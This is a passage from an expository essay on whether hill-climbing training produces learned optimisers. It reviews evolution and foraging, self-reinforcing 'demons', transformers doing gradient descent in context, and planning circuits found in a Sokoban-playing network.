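The two parts reach full strength, $a = b = 1$, after about 4.6 units of time. With three parts that work only together, the same calculation gives 99 units, and with four it gives about 5,000. Weight decay can stop the process. In the three-part case, the parts fade away if decay shrinks them by more than one per cent per unit of time at the start. Gradient descent can cross a gap that looks impassable if one imagines adding whole parts one at a time, but the time this takes grows quickly with the number of parts that have to appear together.

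### Evolution and foraging

Natural selection is also a local process, and it produced animals that plan. If one accepts that people search, it is the one completed case of a hill-climber producing internal search without a designer. It had less information than gradient descent, which can trace an error back to individual weights. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares it to running a business in which the only feedback is whether the firm goes bankrupt, with nothing to indicate which of billions of decisions were bad. In one comparison on Atari games, even a crude gradient-based method needed only between a third and a tenth as much experience as an evolutionary method.

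*Animal Foraging and the Evolution of Goal-Directed Cognition* (Hills, 2006) proposes a path that evolution may have taken, starting with area-restricted search, in which an animal that has just found food turns often and stays close by, and one that has found nothing for a while travels further. *A guide to area‐restricted search* (Dorfman, Hills and Scharf, 2022) reports this behaviour in animals from worms and insects to humans. It tends to occur when resources are clustered and the animal moves around to look for them, remembers recent finds, and doesn't know exactly where the next one is.

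Area-restricted search is similar to the bacterium's runs and tumbles, with the turning rate depending on how recently the animal found food. Despite its name, it need not involve comparing plans. An animal can benefit from remembering only whether it has just found food. Suppose food comes in patches of ten adjacent squares along a line and covers a tenth of the line. After a find, the next square has food nine times out of ten, whereas a random square has food only one time in ten.

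This is the kind of early benefit needed to solve the stepwise problem. A simulation in *Local Orientation and the Evolution of Foraging* (2011) suggests that such a step can also make further steps possible. Foragers that could remember the outcome of their previous search began to behave in new ways, which removed an earlier trade-off and moved the population toward a new local optimum.

Hills's main evidence that foraging developed into cognition is that the two share a mechanism. The signalling chemicals dopamine and glutamate regulate area-restricted search in very different animals, and similar mechanisms control movement and thought in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain. Connections between the prefrontal cortex and the striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia, increase from amphibians to primates. *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic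 refinement* reports the link between dopamine and area-restricted search in nematodes, flatworms, molluscs and vertebrates. It also repeats the suggestion that dopamine's original function was to switch between local and long-range exploration.

Experiments on the nematode *C. elegans* show that the link is causal. Researchers move well-fed worms to a fresh plate and count their sharp turns in one-minute recordings after 5 and 30 minutes. Healthy worms turn less often over time. According to *Behavioral Phenotyping and Pathological Indicators of Parkinson's Disease in C. elegans Models*, damaging or removing the neurons that produce dopamine disrupts or abolishes this pattern, and giving dopamine to worms with faulty dopamine signalling restores it.

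It is less certain that internal search evolved from physical foraging. Hills and Butterfill, in *From foraging to autonoetic consciousness*, describe animals that pause at a choice point while brain areas associated with the outcomes of past decisions there become active. They call this internal foraging and argue that foraging in the world prepared the way for it. If so, area-restricted search was an earlier stage of internal search and may be a component of it. But the worm experiments establish only that dopamine controls foraging in worms. Evolution often reuses old chemical signals for new purposes, which weakens shared chemistry as evidence that one behaviour grew out of the other.

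The case transfers only partly to neural networks. It shows that a local process can produce internal search, and that the intermediate steps may be useful. But a newly initialised network has no foraging ancestor whose mechanisms it could adapt, and a network that learns from text never has to forage.

Evolution also builds brains indirectly. The human genome holds roughly 6 billion bits, too few to specify a brain's 100 trillion or so connections, so genes have to encode compact rules for growing and learning. Hubinger and colleagues call such a restriction an information funnel and think it may favour learned optimisers. Gradient descent has no funnel, because it sets each weight directly. It also gets more detailed feedback than evolution does, which could help it find search sooner or could equally help it tune heuristics until search adds little.

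Vendrov questions how much search contributed to human success, which he attributes mainly to language and imitation because they let people accumulate knowledge that no individual could work out alone. A critic replied that people invented steam engines without having to breed better engineers through generations of trial and error. Culture and search could both be necessary, and we can't separate their effects using a single evolutionary history.

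### Patterns that reinforce themselves

People have also expected hill-climbing to produce kinds of secondary optimisation other than search in the activations. Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* describes a ball rolling down a high-dimensional landscape, with random jolts. Small bumps beside its path steer it. Where bumps push in different directions, the ball follows whichever steers it more effectively, and in some landscapes the bumps along that course keep getting taller. Eventually high walls confine the ball to a long, nearly flat channel, and it no longer reaches the much lower ground nearby.

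Wentworth calls such self-reinforcing patterns "demons". They depend on an optimisation process that uses only local information, and on a feedback loop that makes a pattern better at exploiting this limitation. His most impressive example is the origin of life. Chemical systems drift toward states of lower free energy, but energy barriers slow many reactions. Some early chemicals happened to raise or lower those barriers in ways that produced more copies of themselves. The copies altered more reactions, and natural selection began.

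A reader of the essay looked for the same effect in ordinary gradient descent. The simulation moved a point with 17 coordinates downhill on

$$L(x) = -x_0 + \epsilon \sum_{j=1}^{16} x_j \, s_j(x), \qquad \epsilon = 0.0025.$$

The term $-x_0$ is a steady slope that pushes $x_0$ upward. Each $s_j$ is a repeating pattern of hills and valleys made from five random waves, and the coordinate $x_j$ sets its strength. If a slanting valley in pattern 7 carries the point toward larger values of $x_7$, pattern 7 gets stronger and carries the point further in the same direction. When $x_7$ reaches 100, the pattern has a weight of 0.25, so any part of it with a slope of 4 against $x_0$ cancels the steady slope of 1.

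Each step was 0.2 long, plus random noise of about the same size. For about 2,500 steps, $x_0$ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to strengthen itself, and the other coordinates moved rapidly away from zero. By about step 4,000, the point was in a local valley and $x_0$ had stopped rising.

The result shows that self-reinforcement can stall gradient descent in a landscape built to allow it. The simulation's author called the model contrived and said it revealed little about how common the effect is. It was also uncertain whether the patterns had competed, since another reader reproduced the effect with a single pattern. The author then tried other random landscapes, found some in which the effect didn't appear, and took this as a sign of selection. A commenter disagreed, because in one such landscape the ridges happened to run at right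 angles to $x_0$, and progress also slowed sharply after about 15,000 steps. Perhaps the point just gets caught on the first slanting ridge it meets.

These patterns are not learned optimisers in the sense of the 2019 paper. The simulated point isn't a network and receives no inputs, and the ridges don't generate options or score them against a stored objective. A commenter on *Demons in Imperfect Search* pointed out more generally that a self-reinforcing feedback loop isn't necessarily an optimiser. Wentworth answered a similar worry by looking at the process that selects between patterns rather than at the patterns themselves. A secondary optimiser needs some systematic competition that more effective patterns win, which an ordinary pit lacks because it traps whatever falls in.

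Even competition may not be enough for continued improvement. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* observes that companies vary and markets eliminate some of them, yet companies don't improve from generation to generation as species do, because a successful company can't copy itself faithfully. The patterns in the simulation can grow, but they can't copy themselves as the chemicals in Wentworth's example could, and once the patterns have trapped the point, there are no variants from which a better one could arise.

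## Gradient descent carried out inside a trained network

Some small trained networks appear to run their own hill-climbing procedure in their activations. The evidence comes from in-context learning, in which a network learns a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. For instance, a language model given three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, will often supply the fourth translation. One explanation is that such a network uses gradient descent to fit a small temporary model to the examples.

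### From a gradient step to an attention layer

Suppose there are $N$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, and the temporary model predicts $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$. Its squared-error loss is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

One step of gradient descent from $w = 0$, with step size $\eta$, gives

$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i.$$

For a new input $x_q$, the model therefore predicts

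$$w \cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $w$. To compute it, a network only has to compare the new input with each example's input, multiply each result by that example's answer, and add up the products.

Attention computes something very close to this sum. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, works on a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers. In an attention layer, learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, uses these products to weight the values, and adds the weighted sum to that token. Standard attention first applies softmax, which turns the products into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention skips this step. If the keys are the $x_i$, the values are the $y_i$, the query is $x_q$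 and the layer scales its output by $\eta/N$, linear attention computes exactly the sum above.

The examples (1,2) and (2,4) lie on the line y = 2x, so the right answer for the query 3 is 6. The query's dot products with the inputs 1 and 2 are 3 and 6, and the sum of the answers weighted by these is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. With $\eta = 0.4$, the layer multiplies this sum by 0.2 and returns 6. Softmax attention with the same keys and values would return about 3.9, because it takes a weighted average of 2 and 4, which can't exceed 4.

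A smaller step size needs more layers. With $\eta = 0.2$, the first layer reaches a slope of only 1. It subtracts this slope's predictions from the stored answers, reducing them from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. The next layer applies the same rule to these reduced answers.

| After layer | Answers left to explain | Slope so far | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
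| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

### Whether training finds this solution

This construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, tested whether training produces them. They trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks with ten examples each, where each example paired a list of ten numbers with a one-number answer. Each task used a new random $w$ to generate its answers, so the layer never saw a task twice. For comparison, they built a second layer by hand that performs one gradient step, and tuned its step size.

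On 10,000 new tasks, the two layers had the same average loss and made almost the same predictions. Averaging their weights after a simple rescaling did not raise the loss. This is stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than matching outputs, because averaging the weights of two different algorithms usually produces a layer that performs badly.

The trained layer also lost accuracy just as gradient descent did when von Oswald and colleagues made the inputs larger than those in training. A step size that works for some inputs can be too large for bigger ones. If the examples are (2,4) and (4,8), the correct slope is still 2, but a step size of 0.4 now gives 8.

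However, the single layer could implement few alternatives to gradient descent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) distinguishes what a transformer can implement from what training finds. According to the overview *Context Collapse* (2026), the paper's theoretical result is that a transformer at the lowest possible loss implements one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which adjusts the step size for each direction. The match in a single layer therefore shows that training reached the best available weights, but not that training tends to produce gradient descent over other algorithms that a larger network could run.

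Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to even out the curvature of the loss. If the loss curves four times as sharply in one direction as in another, a step size small enough for the sharper direction makes slow progress in the other. With a correction strength of 0.1, one GD++ transformation changes curvatures of 4 and 1 to 1.44 and 0.81, reducing their ratio from 4 to about 1.8. A five-layer network matched GD++ almost perfectly once each layer had its own step size and correction strength. But averaging the weights now raised the loss, so the evidence about the mechanism is weaker than for one layer.

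These networks received each input and its answer joined in one token. When inputs and answers arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step rather than two, and training took about ten times as long. Shortly before the network's loss fell, the first layer's output started to depend on the neighbouring token. The first layer had apparently learned to pair inputs with answers, leaving the second to do the gradient step.

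### Learning from next-token prediction

These networks may have learned to do regression because they were trained on regression problems. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues instead trained networks to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. In the simplest version, each item was the previous one multiplied by a hidden random matrix, plus some noise. Each sequence had its own matrix, so the network couldn't do well by memorising one.

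A single linear attention layer again learned almost exactly one gradient step. In deeper linear networks, the researchers could replace the 3,200 weights in each attention head with a 16-parameter expression and lose almost no performance. Full transformers with softmax and seven attention layers had nearly the same error as seven steps of a preconditioned method. This agreement is more convincing because the researchers had tuned that method to predict as well as possible, not to imitate the transformers.

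A rival explanation is that the networks look up the most similar earlier item and copy what followed it. In the earlier example, a look-up would return 4 instead of 6, because 2 is the closest input to 3. Picking out a single best match relies on softmax, but when the items had enough dimensions, the researchers could replace any one softmax layer after the first with a linear layer with little loss of performance. Look-up also gets much less accurate as the number of dimensions grows, unlike fitting a linear model.

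The gradient-based account also explains a mistake the networks made when, after this training, the researchers gave them regression examples as a plain sequence. The examples (1,2) and (2,4) become 1, 2, 2, 4. A network that pairs every item with the next one will use the correct pairs 1→2 and 2→4, but also the spurious pair 2→2. The best-fitting slope for all three pairs is 14/9, or about 1.56, instead of 2. In the experiments, the error rose briefly as more examples arrived, then fell. An ordinary least-squares fit to the same pairs showed the same rise. Language models show a similar pattern, though this doesn't prove that the cause is the same.

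### A faster method than gradient descent

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that transformers learn something much faster than gradient descent. They compared the layers of a trained transformer with the steps of iterative Newton's method, which estimates the inverse of the curvature and keeps improving the estimate. For a single slope, let $S$ be the sum of the squared inputs. The method updates an estimate $M$ of $1/S$ by

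$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - S M_k^2,$$

and the slope is $M$ times the sum of the products $x_i y_i$. In the earlier example $S$ is 5 and that sum is 10. If $M$ starts at 0.1, the slopes are 1, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. It takes eight steps to reach Newton's fourth value and sixteen to reach the fifth, because Newton squares the relative error at each update while gradient descent only halves it.

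Fu and colleagues read out a prediction from every layer of the transformer and found that each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton updates. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. Very uneven curvature slows gradient descent badly, but it hardly slowed the transformer.

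This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent in these networks, but weaker evidence against the broader claim. GD++ already corrects for curvature, and Fu and colleagues note that other researchers later found a variant of gradient descent that matches the speed of Newton's method. Their own evidence compares errors and fitted weights, so it shows how fast the network converges but doesn't identify the exact steps. Their theoretical construction needs a whole layer for each Newton update, so it can't exactly describe a layer that makes three updates' worth of progress.

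In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove that transformers with linear attention can, in principle, approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, which predicts categories rather than quantities. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product between inputs with a more flexible measure of similarity.

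Whether the network runs gradient descent or Newton's method matters less for the question of precursors, because both improve a single candidate over successive steps without comparing alternatives. But Newton's method uses more than the local slope, so a network that runs it has learned a better method than the hill-climbing that trained it.

### Language models trained on text

It is much less certain that large language models do any of this. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The second is that this equivalence holds for any transformer trained on ordinary text and any well-defined task. They argue that evidence for the first claim offers little support for the second.

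One of their objections is that the 2022 construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99 per cent of the entries are zero, while the language model LLaMa-7B has far fewer near-zero weights. This objection seems weak to the extent that it depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees can turn a 2×2 matrix with a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere into one in which every entry is 0.5, without changing the computation. Von Oswald and colleagues had also pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need to match their construction.

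Shen and colleagues also found that the language model GPT-J could still learn from examples as its weights changed during training. This result counts against any theory that requires one exact set of weights, but many different weights can implement the same algorithm.

A better objection is that the scaling factor $\eta/N$ depends on the number of examples. If a layer tuned for two examples is given the pairs (1,2) and (2,4) twice each, its sum doubles and it returns 12 instead of 6. The 2022 experiments mostly used a fixed number of examples, but a language model has to work with any number, including none.

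Shen and colleagues' strongest objection is that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples, while gradient descent on a whole batch does not, because it adds up the contributions from all of them. When they gave LLaMa-7B eight examples from a news-classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied with the order. They also found that in-context learning and training the model on the examples changed its outputs in different ways.

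These tests are strong evidence against the idea that reading examples is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole language model on them. They don't rule out that a few layers fit a small temporary model by gradient descent, while other layers add information about order. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is an open hypothesis.

Readers of *Clarifying mesa-optimization* had a similar disagreement. One cited an experiment in which a 12-layer transformer learned to imitate small neural networks from examples about as well as 5,000 steps of gradient descent. At one step per layer, 12 layers can't take 5,000 successive steps, so the result suggests a learning algorithm but not literal gradient descent. One of the essay's authors treated literal gradient descent as a starting hypothesis rather than a finding. *Context Collapse* (2026) still presents gradient descent as one of several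 theoretical accounts, alongside one in which the network averages over hypotheses that fit the examples.

### Layers built to solve the problem exactly

Engineers can also build the optimiser into the network. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that several recent alternatives to standard attention in effect take one gradient step on a small internal loss for each new token. One of these, DeltaNet, updates a temporary linear model using its error on the latest token. With a step size of 0.2 and a starting slope of 0, the model would have a slope of 0.4 after the example (1,2) and 1.68 after (2,4).

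MesaNet's layer instead finds the best linear fit to all the input so far, with a penalty on large weights and the option of gradually forgetting old tokens. Without the penalty, it would reach a slope of 2 after the first example. It finds this fit with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way to solve linear equations. The solver normally takes 30 steps but can stop once its remaining error is small enough. With a suitable error threshold, the average fell to about 9 steps with no loss in performance, whereas cutting the steps equally everywhere made predictions worse, especially late in a text.

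Von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNets of up to a billion parameters on text. On average, the largest MesaNet predicted text about as well as a transformer of the same size and better than earlier recurrent designs, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. Its predictions were better than the transformer's early in a text but worse later. On tasks that require recalling details from the input, it scored about 42 per cent and the transformer about 52 per cent.

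These results show that solving small regression problems helps predict language, but not that ordinary transformers solve such problems, since a hand-built component can improve a network that would never have learned it. The gap in recall also suggests that standard attention does something that fitting a linear model doesn't.

### How many tasks it takes

The regression experiments of 2022 used a new task each time. If training draws on a fixed pool of tasks, a network could memorise the pool and identify which task the current examples come from. Suppose the pool contains only slopes of 1 and 4, and the examples are again (1,2) and (2,4). Slope 1 fits them better, so a network that has memorised the pool will predict 3 for the query 3. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, can fit slopes outside the pool. With a penalty of 0.25, it gives a slope of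 10/5.25, or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on pools of regression tasks of different sizes and compared them with a method that memorises the training tasks and with ridge regression. Each task had up to 16 noisy examples, each with an input of eight numbers. With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, an eight-layer network behaved like the memorising method and did badly on new tasks. As the pool grew, the network's predictions moved toward those of ridge regression.

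The network's behaviour changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. Below it, more training data from the same pool of tasks eventually made the network rely more on memorised tasks. Above it, more data from the same pool made the network more like ridge regression and better at new tasks. This is surprising because memorising would still have given a lower loss on the training tasks than the general method the network learned.

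For a fixed amount of training, performance shifts smoothly from one method to the other as the number of tasks increases. More data per task makes the shift sharper, and Raventós and colleagues infer that it would become abrupt with unlimited data. No experiment can reach that limit, but doubling the batch size and doubling the training time gave the same threshold.

Unexpectedly, smaller networks trained on too few tasks first moved toward ridge regression, the more general method, and then drifted back toward the memorised tasks. The time until they turned back grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks about doubled it. With enough tasks, the networks kept moving toward ridge regression throughout training, which lasted up to two million steps.

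The threshold rose only from about $2^{14}$ to $2^{16}$ tasks when the inputs grew from 8 numbers to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with input length. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced performance. Making a small network larger raised the threshold, presumably because the network could memorise more. Both effects are consistent with the view that limits on a network's weights encourage general methods.

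However, Raventós and colleagues compared only predictions. A network could match ridge regression through gradient descent, Newton's method or something else, so their threshold shows when general learning appears but not which algorithm produces it. The number of tasks may also not be the only factor. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes generalisation to how well the training tasks match the test tasks. Such a threshold is also hard to apply to language models, because there is no agreed way to count the tasks in a collection of text.

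### Whether it counts as learned optimisation

The 2019 definition requires a search for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective. In the regression networks, the options are possible values of $w$. If gradient descent on a network's weights counts as search, gradient descent on a temporary model's weights should too, at least when it takes several steps. A single step from zero is harder to call a search, because it multiplies and adds some numbers once and the only earlier candidate to improve on is zero.

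The objective is a bigger problem. In the three-layer example, the loss falls from 5 to 1.25, then to about 0.31 and 0.08, but the network needn't compute any of these numbers. It holds the part of each answer not yet explained and a rule for reducing it. That rule is the slope of the squared error, so the loss is built into the rule just as $(x^2-2)^2$ is built into Flint's square-root program.

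Changing the objective would therefore mean changing the rule. To minimise the absolute error instead of the squared error, the layer would have to respond to the sign of each error and ignore its size, and the network stores no goal that someone could edit to make it do so. Reversing the direction is easy, though, and only requires flipping the sign of each layer's output. The slopes then become −1, −2.5 and −4.75, and the fit gets steadily worse. The walker that imitated a bacterium could be retargeted in the same way.

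On a strict reading, these networks don't meet the definition, because they have an objective only in the sense that their update rule descends one. On a looser reading, the rule counts as representing the objective, and the deeper networks qualify. Von Oswald and colleagues take the looser view and call their networks a toy model of mesa-optimisation, but say that more work is needed outside their controlled setting.

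In either case, this is good evidence that training by gradient descent can produce hill-climbing inside a network. It is also evidence against a prediction in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that networks would use a messy mixture of heuristics instead of repeating one simple step. But regression suits the arithmetic of attention unusually well, so the prediction may still hold for chess or mazes. The regression networks only improve their fit to the examples in their input. They don't predict the consequences of actions or choose between plans, so they don't show that hill-climbing is a component of learned planning.

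MesaNet comes closer to the strict definition in one respect, because its solver can measure its remaining error and stop accordingly. But engineers wrote that solver. Training determines only which regression problems each layer solves, so von Oswald and colleagues say that training discovers the objectives but not the optimisers.

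## How a Sokoban-playing network learned to plan

Unlike the regression networks, a Sokoban player has to choose actions, some of which it can't undo. The player can push a box but not pull it, so it must stand to the left of a box to move it right, and above a box to move it down. A box in the top-left corner of the board can't be moved, because both of those squares are walls. If that corner isn't a target, the level is unsolvable.

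Some pushes earn an immediate reward but make the level unsolvable. For example, if one box is beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end, pushing the first box onto its target right away seals the corridor. Researchers usually train networks on levels with four boxes. The network gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, gains 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.1 for each step. A network that finishes in 40 steps scores 4 + 10 − 4 = 10, while one that fills three targets, blocks the fourth and keeps moving until step 120 scores 3 − 12 = −9.

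In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a model-free recurrent network to play Sokoban. Its activations form a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. A channel is one of those 32 numbers taken across the whole board. The network updates its channels with kernels, small tables of weights that it uses to compute a square's new value from the three-by-three block around it. Each kernel uses the same weights at every square. Before each move, the network performs three rounds of computation, running all three layers in each round.

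After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99 per cent of the test levels. I2A, a system with a built-in component for simulating the future, solved 84 per cent. A value iteration network, whose structure is modelled on a standard planning calculation, solved 56 per cent.

### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour rather than by mechanism. In one test, they held the player still at the start of a level while the network went on computing, and the network solved more levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) puts the gain in the solve rate at 4.7 per cent with six of these "thinking steps". *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for showing the network the first position ten times, so it is unclear how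 many steps the gain required.

Improvement with extra computation isn't conclusive evidence of search, so the levels that the network solved only with extra time are more informative. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that, without that time, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on these levels. The extra computation seems to help mainly by preventing greedy pushes like the one at the mouth of the corridor.

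The trained network also gains thinking time on its own. It sometimes walks in a loop and returns to its starting square without touching a box, although every step lowers its score by 0.1 points. The 2024 study counted 13,702 such loops on levels of medium difficulty, and most began within the first five steps. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the network then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. So the loops seem to matter mostly for the time they provide. Training could easily favour them, because a six-step loop loses 0.6 points and finishing the level earns 10, so the loop raises the expected score if it raises the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points.

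### Reading the routes and changing them

To find out what the network computes in that time, Bush and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies activations by weights, adds up the results for each category and picks the category with the highest total. One of their probes took the 32 activations for a single square in one layer and predicted which direction the next box to leave that square would move, or that no box would leave it again. With five categories, it had only 160 weights, too few to work out a route by itself.

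In the second layer, the probes' F1 scores for the four directions were between 0.91 and 0.93. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed arrows and false ones.) A probe given only the contents of the square itself scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. That is a weak comparison, since one square contains little information about a route, but even probes given a three-by-three patch of the board scored only about 0.4.

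The network's plan appears to be more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves. Each arrow gives the direction of the next push from a square, but not when the push will happen. Bush and colleagues tested for a list of moves by training much larger probes to predict the network's action at each of the next ten steps, but these did only slightly better than probes given the board.

The same researchers built 80 levels with a corridor trap like that described above. Without thinking steps, the network solved at least half of the levels whose corridors were two squares long. To reach that rate, it needed one thinking step for corridors of four squares, two for ten squares and three for 14. In the longest corridors, the player's planned path grew backward from the box at the far end. When the path reached the target at the entrance, the network changed its plan for the nearby box from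 pushing it onto the target to pushing it out of the way. The network therefore changes a present action because of something it will need to do later, and takes longer to do so when the relevant part of the level is further away.

To test whether the arrows cause behaviour, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network chose the short option. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. In the third layer, this made the network solve the level by the long way in 98.8 per cent of the player-path levels and 80.6 per cent of the box-route levels, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent for random patterns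 of similar size. The box edits worked less well in the first layer, succeeding in 56.2 per cent of levels, compared with 31.5 per cent for random patterns.

The network failed all of another 200 corridor levels when it had to move immediately, but solved most of them when it had thinking steps first. Adding the right arrows directly also let it solve levels of this kind without those steps. This links the arrows to the gain from thinking time that Guez and colleagues had measured in behaviour.

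On difficult levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that editing a box's direction changed its movement as intended only 49.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 82.5 per cent when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for any of the three alternative directions without getting the box stuck. When they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped, it usually formed a better one and followed it, so the routes recover from disturbance in Flint's sense.

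### When planning appeared in training

Bush and colleagues trained their network for 250 million steps and saved a copy every million steps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes for each copy, because a copy's future moves depend on how it plays. They also gave each copy 1,000 medium levels and counted how many more it solved with five thinking steps than without them.

The arrows and the benefit from thinking steps both largely appeared early in these 50 million steps. The copies in which the probes found clear routes were the ones that gained reliably from thinking steps. After 50 million steps, the probes still scored somewhat lower than on the finished network, so the routes continued to improve.

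Part of this agreement may arise because play becomes more regular during training, which would raise probe scores with or without planning. The probes predict the network's own moves, and early in training those moves are almost random, so no probe could predict them well. However, Bush and colleagues also measured how much the routes improved within a single copy between the first and fifteenth rounds of computation before it moved. This improvement also appeared early in training, in the same copies that solved more levels when they had time to compute. More regular play doesn't explain why a copy's routes improve before it moves.

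The 2024 study trained its network for two billion steps. Most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and the benefit grew a little more up to 200 million. After that it held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network developed better heuristics for when to think on medium levels, which would mean that it learned some of its heuristics after it learned to plan.

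Taufeeque and colleagues later looked at the weights themselves in saved copies of this network. In the finished network, each direction for a box strengthens itself and weakens the other directions. They scored this pattern by

$$\frac{s - c}{|s| + |c|},$$

where $s$ is the average weight from a direction to itself and $c$ is the average weight from one direction to another. The score was about −1 during the first 10 million steps, and it reached +1 by 19 million, less than 1 per cent of the way through training.

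The score depends heavily on the signs of the weights, so its jump doesn't show that the competition appeared suddenly. By the end of training $s$ was about 0.5 and $c$ about −0.2, which gives $0.7/0.7 = 1$. Weights a hundred times smaller, 0.005 and −0.002, would also give 1. The jump therefore marks when the weights had the right signs, and their sizes kept growing long after it. The competition also doesn't look like a stronger form of something already present, since the early weights had the opposite signs, although they were so close to zero that this may mean nothing.

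These results are the closest anyone has come to testing, on a planning network, whether planning develops from a simpler earlier stage, but they don't settle the question. They show that route-like activations and the ability to use extra time appear early and together. They don't identify a simpler mechanism that planning grew out of, and none of these studies damaged an early mechanism to see whether planning still appeared. The network that Guez and colleagues trained already solved 80 per cent of the easier test levels by 20 million steps, so such a test would probably have to come before then, and any stage of purely greedy play is probably short.

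### How the network builds a route

The 2025 study inspected all 96 channels one by one instead of using probes. Many had a plain meaning. For example, when a "box down" channel is strongly active at a square, a box that reaches that square will go down. Taufeeque and colleagues found 59 channels that they call path channels, of which 20 are for the directions of boxes, 10 are for the directions of the player and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 include channels for the player's next action and for the locations of targets, as well as 21 that the researchers couldn't interpret.

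Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may cross the same square at different times in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later direction until the first box has passed, and then the activation moves into a short-term channel.

A route takes shape in several steps, which overlap in time:

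1. Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to the boxes, the player and the targets. This produces short segments at both ends of a possible route.
2. Other kernels extend these segments one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The kernels that continue in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn a corner, so a segment tends to go straight until something blocks it.
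3. Walls, targets and boxes contribute negative values that stop a segment from running through them.
4. The extension kernels also spread negative values. If a segment runs into a dead end, the negative value there travels back along it and weakens it, which lets another branch grow.
5. Where short-term channels for different directions are active at the same square, they suppress one another until one direction remains.
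6. The network copies the box route into the player's channels, shifted by a square because the player must stand behind the box. It then reads off the direction at the player's current square and makes that move.

The fourth step is a form of backtracking. In a 20-by-20 level the researchers designed, the segment growing back from the target reached a junction and went straight up, because straight extension is stronger. It met a wall, turned, and met another wall. Negative activation then spread back toward the junction, and the other branch became active and joined the segment coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the final wall to be positive, the network's route went through the wall instead. They repeated the test on transitions from 512 levels in which a planned square had suddenly lost more than half its activation next to a square with negative activation.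 Forcing the negative value to be positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses, such as competition between directions.

That competition can be written in miniature. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activations for "down" and "right" at one square, with both limited to values between 0 and 1, and let each strengthen itself and weaken the other:

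$$a' = 1.5a - 0.5b, \qquad b' = 1.5b - 0.5a.$$

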